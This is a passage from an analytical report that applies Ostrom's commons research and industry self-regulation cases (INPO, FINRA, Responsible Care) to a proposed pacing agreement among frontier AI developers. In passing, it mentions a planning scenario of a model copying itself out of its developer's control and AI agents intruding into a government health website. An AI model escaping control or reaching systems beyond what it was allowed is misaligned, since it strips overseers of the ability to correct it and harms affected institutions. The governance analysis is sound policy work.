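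Water is usually scarce there. It passes down each channel in a fixed order, and each farmer in turn opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. A farmer who is not ready misses his turn, so the next in line waits nearby and can easily see what the farmer ahead of him is doing. Guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canals. They answer to the syndic, an official whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the canal himself.

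Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court made up of the syndics of seven canals. It meets on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral, with no lawyers but many onlookers. The presiding officer questions the parties and anyone else who can help. The court then decides immediately under the rules of the canal involved, and that canal's syndic takes no part in the decision. A farmer who thinks a neighbour or a guard has cheated him can therefore get a decision within about a week from people who understand irrigation.

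The figures on breaches come from Castellón, a nearby irrigation district with a similar structure. Its books of fines survive for two years and record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers started the rest. About 42 per cent of the fines were for trying to get water illegally, and the others were for harm such as flooding a road or a neighbour's field.

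Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in total. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to a breach rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers resisted the temptation about 97 per cent of the time.

The rules authorised high fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most, depending on the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what they could afford. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine, and the accuser got the rest as a small reward for reporting the breach. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once. About a third of the farmers would have encountered a guard in a year, which must have made it obvious that someone was checking.

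Japanese mountain villages show more clearly how penalties could rise. Most of them hired "detectives" to patrol the shared forests and meadows on horseback. An occasional offender might settle the matter by giving the detective some cash and sake. The village also confiscated his tools, his horse and whatever he had gathered, and he had to pay a fine to get the tools and horse back. For the most serious offences, it could ostracise or even banish him.

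Villagers could also use discretion when the rule was in doubt. In Hirano, a detective once found thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles on land that was still closed. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village still penalised them, but the fine was a donation to the school.

### Taking turns at Alanya

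In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. The competition raised their costs and sometimes led to violence. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system by trial and error.

Each September they list every licensed fisher and every usable fishing site, with the sites far enough apart that one net does not block another. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day from September to January, and one site west every day from January to May. The fish migrate along the coast in one direction and then the other, so everyone gets a fair chance at them.

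The rotation makes monitoring almost effortless. A fisher due at a good site arrives early and immediately notices anyone who has taken his place. The others support him because they want the same protection when their turn comes. The fishers have easily settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

Ostrom nevertheless rated Alanya as fragile. Its rules divide up the fishing sites but do not limit the number of boats, and the fishers have no regular forum for revising the rules. A rush of newcomers could undo the arrangement.

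### Why users watch one another

Ostrom found that people generally kept the rules as long as most others did, and that they tolerated some lapses. In the simplest model in the previous section, one discovered breach ends cooperation permanently. She found no group that behaved this way, in her own cases or in others she had read about.

During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village was taking wood from the commons illegally. The inspectors said nothing because they sympathised with the offenders and thought the problem was temporary. The offenders tried not to take too much, and the commons survived. Another village was much stricter during a severe drought, when a single broken dike could ruin the neighbours. The guards were as tempted as anyone else, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

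Ostrom explained such behaviour using the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance", which she borrowed from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Most taxpayers choose to pay even when nobody is forcing them at that moment, but they know the state can punish evaders, which assures them that others are paying too. The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied provided that assurance themselves.

Monitoring benefits the whole group, but the monitor bears the burden, so users need a reason to do it. Good rules provide part of the reason by making monitoring easy, as in Alanya, or rewarding it, as in Castellón. Monitoring also helps the monitor, even when he finds no cheating, because it tells him whether it is safe to keep complying. The principles therefore depend on one another, because users who help write the rules can choose ones that are easy to check, and regular checking lets them keep penalties low.

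### A failure at Mawelle

Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, had clever rules and still failed. Its fishers caught anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long, and the beach had room for only two at once. The villagers queued the nets and rotated them between the two sides of the beach, so that each had a turn at the best place and time. The researcher Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute over the order, although the village was otherwise violent.

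The queue worked well with about 20 nets. A 1933 law limited nets to the 32 then registered, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory opened up the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets, even though the extra ones no longer increased the total catch.

Most fishers wanted a limit, and for a time officials supported one. But in the 1960s the leaders of two village factions used their political connections to get another 24 nets registered. The other fishers tried to leave the new nets out by restarting the queue before their turn. That led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets went in. In 1971 the average net was used only seven times.

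Ostrom stresses that the Mawelle fishers knew exactly what the extra nets would do. They had working rules for taking turns and good information about breaches, but they could not keep newcomers out once politicians were willing to let them in. Mawelle lacked clear boundaries and government respect for local rules, which are the first and seventh of Ostrom's principles.

### Ending a pumping race in Los Angeles

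Some of the most useful evidence comes from Los Angeles, where Ostrom did fieldwork in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Cities, water companies and other producers there pumped from shared underground basins. California law based many water rights on a record of continuous use, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their pumping later. A producer that held back could also expect its rivals to take the water it left.

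The Raymond Basin had been losing more water than it gained since 1913. The city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. For nearly a decade it helped refill the basin by spreading floodwater over the ground, which benefited everyone, but by the 1930s it was no longer willing to do this for producers that contributed nothing. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut in pumping, failed, and went to court in 1937.

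Water producers in the Raymond Basin and two other basins eventually negotiated settlements that defined their water rights. By Ostrom's count, the three basins met only two of the eight principles before the settlements and all eight afterwards. This comparison is more informative than comparing a Swiss pasture with a Turkish harbour, because the place and many of the users stayed the same. The users wrote the terms themselves, but under the pressure of litigation, and the courts could enforce the result.

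Similar methods failed in the Mojave Desert. The region had 15 basins, and water users could not agree on whether every basin was short of water. The local water agency treated the whole area as one basin and tried to settle first with the largest pumpers. Smaller users objected, the dispute turned into a bitter political fight, and the agency suspended its lawsuit in 1974. Ostrom concluded that people who have different pictures of a problem may fail to solve it even when they have the legal means.

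### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Field cases cannot show how the same group would have behaved under other rules, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner ran experiments with an artificial common-pool resource for *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who thought promises were only words unless someone had the power to enforce them.

Players repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared pool whose returns fell if the group put in too much. In some experiments they could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. In others they could not talk but could pay to fine one another. In a third set, they could talk once and then had repeated opportunities to impose fines.

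Talk alone raised earnings considerably, and repeated talk helped more than a single discussion. Fines alone helped much less, because the players spent most of the gain punishing one another. The most successful groups discussed the problem and then chose to adopt fines. They earned close to the maximum, even after paying for enforcement, and rarely broke their agreements. The result supports Ostrom's third principle as well as her fifth, since penalties worked best when the players had agreed to them. The stakes were small, though, and the players did not have to worry about newcomers or politicians.

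### How strong is the evidence?

Later field research has mostly supported the principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good empirical support for them. They also proposed splitting three of the principles in two. They split the monitoring principle because watching the users and watching the condition of the resource are different tasks, and a group may do only one.

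There are still reasons for caution. Ostrom derived the principles from cases she chose because they had lasted, so it is no surprise that those cases fit. The fragile and failed cases are a better test. None of the failures met more than three of the eight principles, but the table includes only five failures. Groups that collapsed early are also less likely to have left records like Castellón's books of fines.

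The direction of causation is also uncertain. A weekly court may help farmers cooperate, or farmers who already cooperate may find it easier to run a court. Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and would not claim that all of them were necessary.

Survival also doesn't prove that a system works as well as it could. In a comparison of the Spanish systems, Valencia's farmers used their other inputs, such as labour, least efficiently, while Alicante's farmers, who buy and sell water at auction, used them most efficiently.

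Most of the groups Ostrom studied were small and local. The largest had about 15,000 users, and each resource lay within a single country. In the long-lasting cases, the members did not differ greatly in wealth or skills. They lived side by side, farmed the same land year after year and expected their children to inherit it, so they had strong reasons to care about the distant future. A handful of competing AI companies may not share those reasons.

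## How far do a few AI firms resemble the groups Ostrom studied?

The fishers of Alanya knew that they shared a fishing ground. It is less obvious what a slower pace would protect for all five AI developers when they compete for the same customers. How much of Ostrom's work applies to the developers depends on what they share.

### What would the developers be sharing?

Ostrom counts fisheries, bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers as common-pool resources. A weather forecast, like a fishery, is hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so economists call it a public good. The table classifies what AI developers might share by how hard it is to keep others from using it and whether one user leaves less for the rest.

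| Candidate | Hard to keep anyone out? | Does one company's use leave less for others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work to catch up | Yes | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| Public trust in AI companies | Partly | Yes | Roughly a common-pool resource |
| Tolerance by regulators | Mostly | Yes | Roughly a common-pool resource |
| Published safety methods | Yes | No | Public good |
| Freedom from an AI catastrophe | Yes | No | Public good |
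| Chips and skilled researchers | No | Yes | Private goods |

One of Ostrom's less obvious examples, a stream's capacity to absorb waste, helps explain the first row. Each factory that discharges into the stream leaves less capacity for the rest. Similarly, testers, safety researchers and the people who defend computer systems can deal with only so much new capability in a year. When one developer releases a stronger model and its rivals match it, all of them have less time to prepare for what comes next. If capabilities advance no faster than safety work, the remaining capacity holds steady, as a fish stock does when fishers catch no more than the fish replace. The comparison is loose because nobody can measure this capacity the way fishers can count their catch.

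Trust and tolerance also shrink when one company misuses them. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, Australia proposed new duties for every frontier company. But an agreement to protect the industry's standing could lead companies to hide accidents instead of preventing them. So for a pacing agreement, the shared resource is best defined as the time left for safety work to catch up with capabilities.

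Public goods need a different kind of agreement from common-pool resources, because people contribute too little to a public good but take too much from a common-pool resource. Ostrom notes that the temptation to free-ride is the same in both cases, but her lessons about sharing out a scarce supply apply only to common-pool resources. Those lessons apply to a speed limit, which shares out a scarce supply, but not to a promise to publish safety methods, which commits firms to contributing.

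Some contributions to AI safety are easier to make than others, according to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues. A company can share testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms without revealing much about how to build better models. But research on aligning models or making them more reliable often makes them more capable too, so sharing it may help rivals speed up.

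### The cases Ostrom left out

Ostrom (1990) limited her study to renewable resources with 50 to 15,000 users, who could harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders. She also excluded any group able to form a cartel and move the market price. Frontier AI developers fall outside all of these limits except perhaps renewability, so her principles may not apply to them.

Other work on the commons is more encouraging. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that findings from small settings are relevant to international cooperation because the underlying problem has a similar logic. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, found most of Ostrom's principles applicable to global resources and the risks of new technologies, but thought the list needed changes.

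Stern names six traits that local commons tend to share. They are small in area, they have at most a few thousand users, and those users draw on them deliberately. The costs of overuse fall mainly on the users, who share a culture and can learn from experience. Frontier AI developers are also few and, to some extent, share a culture. But the effects of their work are global, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

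The firms have some of the advantages of a village. They deal with one another repeatedly over standards, security threats and government policy. Several depend on the same chip supplier, Nvidia. Staff also move between them. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Musk was one of OpenAI's founders. The employees who signed the summer's statement on pacing came from rival companies but described the problem in the same words. Ostrom regards shared norms as a form of social capital, because people who expect others to keep promises can do less monitoring and punishing. But a shared history does not guarantee trust, since old colleagues can also bear grudges.

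### The eight principles, one by one

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses Ostrom's principles to classify AI projects such as data cooperatives, public supercomputers and jointly built open models. He rates how well developed each principle is for five resources: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy. Members of these projects pool something, whereas frontier developers keep their data and models to themselves, so his ratings bear on them only indirectly. Judged directly, the developers compare with Ostrom's groups as follows:

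1. Clear boundaries: half met. Anyone can list the leading developers, but a company outside the agreement can use up the shared time as easily as a member. Stern thinks it makes little sense to draw boundaries around a global resource.
2. Rules that suit conditions and spread the burden fairly: not met. A common speed limit would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Meta. Stern mentions a proposal to give countries 40-year carbon budgets instead of targets for a single year, because emissions do lasting damage. A developer could similarly have a budget for all its training over two years, though better algorithms would let it do more with the same computing power.
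3. Participation in making the rules: easy for the companies, since five of them can fit round a table, but so far only three are designing the Standards Authority. The people who would suffer from an accident have no part in it.
4. Monitoring: partly met. Garrido-Merchán rates monitoring as strong for computing power and models, partly because a few firms make the chips and chips are easy to count. But a farmer in Valencia could see his neighbour's gate, and a developer cannot see into a rival's data centre. Embedded evaluators can, but nothing announced so far makes them answerable to the other developers.
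5. Graduated sanctions: missing. The developers have announced no penalties in any of their joint arrangements, let alone a rising scale. Sanctions and energy are also the least developed areas in Garrido-Merchán's classification. He gives the example of hospitals that train a shared model without pooling patient records. If one hospital sends in corrupted results, the others can only expel it. His ratings rest on his own reading of the literature, and he calls them "a map, not a measurement".
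6. Quick and cheap dispute resolution: missing. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that AI companies, governments and infrastructure operators lack even an agreed path for escalating a problem that affects several of them.
7. Government recognition: uncertain, because the White House has neither backed the planned Standards Authority nor ruled it out.
8. Several layers of organisation: in their early stages. Company boards, a planned industry body and a government task force all have some role, but nobody has settled how they fit together.

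By this count, the developers do not fully meet any of Ostrom's eight design principles, and none of her failed cases met more than three. The developers could do much to improve monitoring, sanctions and dispute resolution themselves, but boundaries and recognition depend much more on outsiders and governments.

### Less room for mistakes

Ostrom expected people to find good rules by trial and error, and accepted that some early attempts would end in disaster. Alanya's fishers spent more than a decade working out their rules. A bad season did not destroy the fishery, and no fisher could catch all the future fish in one night. An AI developer, however, might gain a decisive lead or cause irreversible harm before the group has learned what its rules should be.

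Rules for AI developers would also have to change faster than any in Ostrom's successful cases. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, observe that local institutions have sustained resources for centuries but often fail when change is rapid. Valencia's farmers could keep rules for generations because the way water behaves didn't change, but a limit on AI training could be out of date within months if developers found a cheaper way to get the same capability.

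Differences in size and wealth are probably less serious, since the water producers of the Raymond Basin reached a settlement even though Pasadena was far larger than the rest.

Cooperating to avoid a danger is harder when nobody knows where it begins. Mengesha points to experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When the players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which capabilities would be too dangerous. They might do better to agree on a limit for something they can measure, such as computing power, than to wait until they agree on where the danger begins.

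Mengesha mainly criticizes the companies' safety policies for concentrating on prevention and including little about how the companies would act together if prevention failed. He proposes a public register of emergency plans. A panel of independent experts would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would then file plans setting out what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company might have to put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

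This would let rivals learn about one another's intentions without waiting for an accident. The idea is untested, and Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out. He also argues that the scheme would be useful even if only some companies took part. That argument seems right for emergency plans, which still help if Meta files none. It is less convincing for a limit on pace, because a company that stays outside can keep advancing and reduce the time the others gain by slowing down.

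### How long before outsiders catch up?

Ostrom noticed that people who have limited their use of a resource for years begin to care less about the future if others can destroy the resource anyway. In the Sri Lankan fishing village of Mawelle, a system for taking turns broke down in much the same way when newcomers kept adding nets. For AI developers, the strength of this effect depends on how far outsiders lag behind them.

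Suppose outsiders are m months behind, meaning they would need m months at their present speed to reach the leaders' current level. If the leaders slow to a fraction s of the outsiders' speed, the outsiders catch up after m / (1 − s) months. The lags in the table are illustrative.

| Outsiders' lag | Leaders stop completely | Leaders go at half speed | Leaders go at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
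| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If outsiders are six months behind, a complete stop gives the leaders half a year before they lose their lead. Slowing to three-quarters speed gives them two years, but their own continued progress uses up some of that time. They would probably abandon the agreement before the outsiders caught up, since few boards would wait until their whole lead was gone.

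The real figure could be higher or lower. Outsiders learn from the leaders' published research and released models, so if the leaders slow down, outsiders may slow down too. But customers, investors and impatient researchers may move to companies that haven't slowed down. Comparing released models can also understate the leaders' advantage, because they keep some of their best models unreleased, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

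Signatories have the least room to slow down when a leading American company declines to join. If xAI or Meta were level with them, even a mild slowdown would put the non-member ahead. But such a company operates under the same government as the signatories and buys from many of the same suppliers, so there are ways to put pressure on it.

Most of that pressure does not affect Chinese developers, and American companies cannot bring them in by private agreement if Beijing objects. The Chinese developers' lag gives the American companies some time to act first, but it also limits how long those companies can wait for a deal between states.

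Open-weight models create a further difficulty, whichever country they come from, because a developer that later joins the agreement cannot recall models it has already released. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore the time available to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes freely available. If a closed model finds serious flaws in widely used software, for example, its developer has roughly that long to help fix them before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws.

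Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between problems whose solution depends on the weakest participant and problems that one breakthrough can solve for everybody. Preventing a disaster is largely the first kind of problem, since an unsafe model from any country can do harm elsewhere. But if the signatories used a year of slower progress to find a better way of controlling AI agents, outsiders could adopt it too. A short slowdown might then be worthwhile even if it did not slow outsiders, provided the signatories published the method and it did not also help others build more dangerous models.

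A pacing agreement would need to state what happens when outsiders come too close to catching up. According to Mengesha, Anthropic has proposed that safety policies let a developer lower its required safeguards if another company passes a capability threshold without them. He objects that this relaxes a commitment without limiting the harm. It also lets the least careful developer set the standard. A better clause might let members speed up again while keeping their tests and security measures.

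### Who speaks for the public?

The farmers in Ostrom's cases protected water they needed themselves. AI developers that agreed to slow down might protect the public, but they might also restrict supply at the public's expense. Customers could wait longer for better models and pay more for existing ones, while the companies spent less on competing with one another. Ostrom left cartels out of her analysis because their decisions affect other people as well as their members.

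Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good may weaken the accountability of the few developers and states best able to prevent harm. They add that poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their own development if they had no say in them.

One reply is to let outsiders help make the rules. Stern thinks the principle that users should help make the rules needs to specify which groups should help make which rules in large commons, where the people who cause the damage are often not the ones who suffer it. He would also combine scientific analysis with discussion among everyone affected. For AI, that could mean including customers, smaller developers, independent scientists and representatives of the public in whatever body sets the pace of development.

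A seat for outsiders would help most with decisions where the companies' interests differ from the public's. Outsiders could ask why a limit was necessary, and whether it applied only to training more powerful models or also to selling existing ones. They would need access to the evidence and enough expert help to understand it. They would also need more than a single vote, because five company representatives could always outvote them. A veto over any rule that restricted sales or prices would give them some real power without letting them block a limit on training.

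## What happened when rivals in other industries policed themselves?

Fishing villages are an imperfect guide to competing companies, but several industries have also tried to police themselves. In the United States, nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, stockbrokers answer to a regulator funded by their fees, and chemical manufacturers adopted a safety programme in which each company graded itself for more than a decade.

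### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Camacho explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that they reasoned another accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gave the first in-depth account of the changes that followed and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

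INPO describes its methods in its own chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. About 375 people work at INPO, some of them on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025. INPO visits every plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 experts and a visit whose size depends on the plant's performance. The inspectors watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and score the plant from 1 to 5.

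The utility's chief executive hears the result in person. INPO's president has also traditionally shown the chief executives one another's ratings at an annual meeting, where a poor score is embarrassing. The reports are otherwise confidential, because INPO thinks plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could read them. One exception is the industry's mutual insurer, which receives the reports, and the results affect each company's premiums. INPO also makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a plant has failed to report.

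*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. INPO instead applies pressure in stages. A weak plant gets closer monitoring and a recovery plan. If the utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

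A company that resists may have to appear before INPO's board, which consists mainly of the heads of other utilities. INPO has no separate court for disputes. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, but senior executives then reviewed it and gave it more authority.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much this pressure could achieve. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running for more than two years, until the government ordered it to shut down in March 1987. The NRC's chairman later said that investigators had found pervasive inattention among control room operators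 and that managers had failed to correct it.

On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Philadelphia Electric about what he called its "serious performance problems". Although INPO usually worked confidentially, it asked for the letter to be disclosed. Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC with a note that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) links his resignation to INPO's criticism, which included the charge that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation.

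INPO spotted the problems early, but its private warnings did not get them fixed, and the NRC ordered the plant to close. INPO's criticism probably helped change the company's leadership, but only after the reactors had shut down.

### INPO's results and its new doubters

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. By the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 per cent of its full output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. INPO supplied these figures, and they do not separate the effects of its work from those of the NRC's. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study which found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

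INPO membership is voluntary. Every utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but INPO now has to persuade the many start-ups that plan to build new types of reactor to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

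The NRC, the regulator that backs INPO, may also be getting weaker. It plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended many of its planned changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He was on loan to INPO when Donald Trump nominated him to the commission. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of a February roundtable, warns that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. The success of self-regulation can thus become a reason to cut back the public oversight it relies on.

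### Stockbrokers and FINRA

FINRA, the brokers' regulator that AI executives often cite as a model, grew out of the stock-market crash of 1929. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 and in 1938 allowed brokers to form associations that policed their members under the SEC's supervision. The largest association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

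Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker cannot leave to avoid its rules without also giving up the business. None of the AI developers' promises are binding in this way.

FINRA's own staff examine the firms and search trading data for signs of abuse. In 2024 FINRA processed an average of 716 billion market events a day, reviewed about 75,000 advertisements and other sales messages, and received almost 12,000 complaints from investors, according to its *Key Statistics*. Published guidelines suggest a range of penalties for each type of breach and recommend harsher ones for repeat offenders, so a firm can estimate the likely penalty in advance.

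| FINRA's penalties | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 743 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits | $60.7m | $64.4m | $75.6m |
| Compensation for customers | $25.2m | $26.2m | $24.0m |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| People suspended | 375 | 328 | 354 |
| People barred | 246 | 227 | 182 |

FINRA imposes most of its serious penalties on individuals. Between 2020 and 2024, it expelled 19 firms and barred about 1,100 people. It sometimes does both, as when it expelled Reid & Rudiger and barred the firm's two founders for trading excessively in customers' accounts (FINRA, *News Releases & Statements*).

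Many cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case. The panel usually has a professional hearing officer as chair and two members from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) reports that Wilson-Davis, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, faced a $490,000 fine, and one of its executives, Byron Barkley, faced a $25,000 fine and a six-month suspension from management roles. Both appealed the council's decision to the SEC in August 2025.

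The SEC can overturn FINRA's penalties, must approve most of its rules, and inspects it. This gives brokers some protection against a regulator that their competitors help run, and the public some protection against one that is too lenient.

These totals measure FINRA's activity, not how honestly brokers behave. Fewer cases could mean less misconduct or less effort to find it. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. Total penalties rose from $87 million to $154 million, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* notes that fines would have fallen by 15 per cent without a single $26 million fine on the trading platform Robinhood.

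Critics make opposing complaints about FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives of small brokerages have long felt singled out because they lack the resources to fight back. It also quotes an analysis of the 2025 figures that describes a "significant reining-in" of enforcement. FINRA has commissioned an outside review of its enforcement programme.

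### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

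The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no targets for pollution. One code told companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself every year and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. Members discussed problems at meetings. The association's policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had not removed any. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No regulator enforced the codes, and antitrust rules limited how far companies could punish one another.

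King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using a federal register in which American factories report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

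King and Lenox then had to allow for the fact that big plants, and plants making certain products, pollute more. For each product group and year they estimated a plant's expected emissions as

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²,

where s is the plant's size and the other terms are numbers fitted to the data. Each plant's score depended on how far its actual emissions were above or below E*. They could then ask whether members' scores improved faster than those of other companies, allowing for such things as size and how well known the company was. (To measure that, they asked business students which names they recognised.)

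The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, membership made no significant difference. That test used less evidence because it relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

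The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Companies outside Responsible Care improved faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' attention towards non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study measured routine emissions, not accidents.

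The obvious explanation is that dirty companies had the most to gain from membership and did not have to change much to keep it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also discusses free riding, in which companies that do nothing benefit from an industry's better reputation. Because the members had joined forces to protect that reputation, their association could help them by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

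The association replaced its codes with a new management system and required outside verification of members' security measures, according to the industry's response in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required outside certification of the management systems too. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King looks back on the research, cites a federal report that credited the study with directly helping to improve the programme.

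Certification was an improvement because companies could no longer just grade their own work. But a company can be certified for having the right procedures without polluting less. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether certification affected pollution.

### What the stronger systems have in common

| | INPO | FINRA | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|---|
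| What prompted it | Three Mile Island | The 1929 crash and the laws that followed | Bhopal and falling public trust |
| Who checks members | INPO staff and employees of other members | FINRA staff | Each member checks itself |
| Heaviest penalty | Suspension of membership | Expulsion, which ends the firm's business | Expulsion from the trade association, not used by the late 1990s |
| Who hears disputes | Chief executives and INPO's board | Hearing panels, an appeals council, the SEC and the courts | Informal meetings of members |
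| State power behind it | The NRC can shut a reactor | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | No regulator enforced the codes |
| Results | Fewer unexpected shutdowns, though the NRC also played a part | Many penalties, but an unclear effect on misconduct | No faster improvement than among non-members |

A bad reputation helped create all three systems. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes emerge in industries the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. But chemical companies shared a reputation just as nuclear utilities did, and it did not make the members of Responsible Care clean up faster. A shared reputation seems to better explain why companies start policing themselves than whether they succeed. Australia's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents showed that AI developers already share a reputation.

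INPO and FINRA also had inspectors from outside the company and a regulator that could act on what they found. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Similarly, the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill asked whether oil companies could create a body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight", as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported.

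AI developers have only part of this arrangement. Two of them have promised to admit embedded evaluators. But no American agency has clear authority to shut down an unsafe AI system the way the NRC can shut down a reactor, and the planned Standards Authority has no government backstop.

The power to exclude a member matters only if the member needs to belong. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer work as a broker. A utility that left INPO could keep its licence, but its insurer and the NRC would ask why it had left. A chemical company that lost its membership could go on making chemicals. An AI developer outside the Standards Authority would be in much the same position as the chemical company, unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

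Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a legal incentive for developers to seek private certification. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, so losing the certificate could be expensive. Certification would be voluntary, however, and several certifiers could compete. Despite Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom, a developer might still look for the most lenient certifier, an option that brokers and nuclear utilities do not have.

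### Utilities were not rivals in the same way

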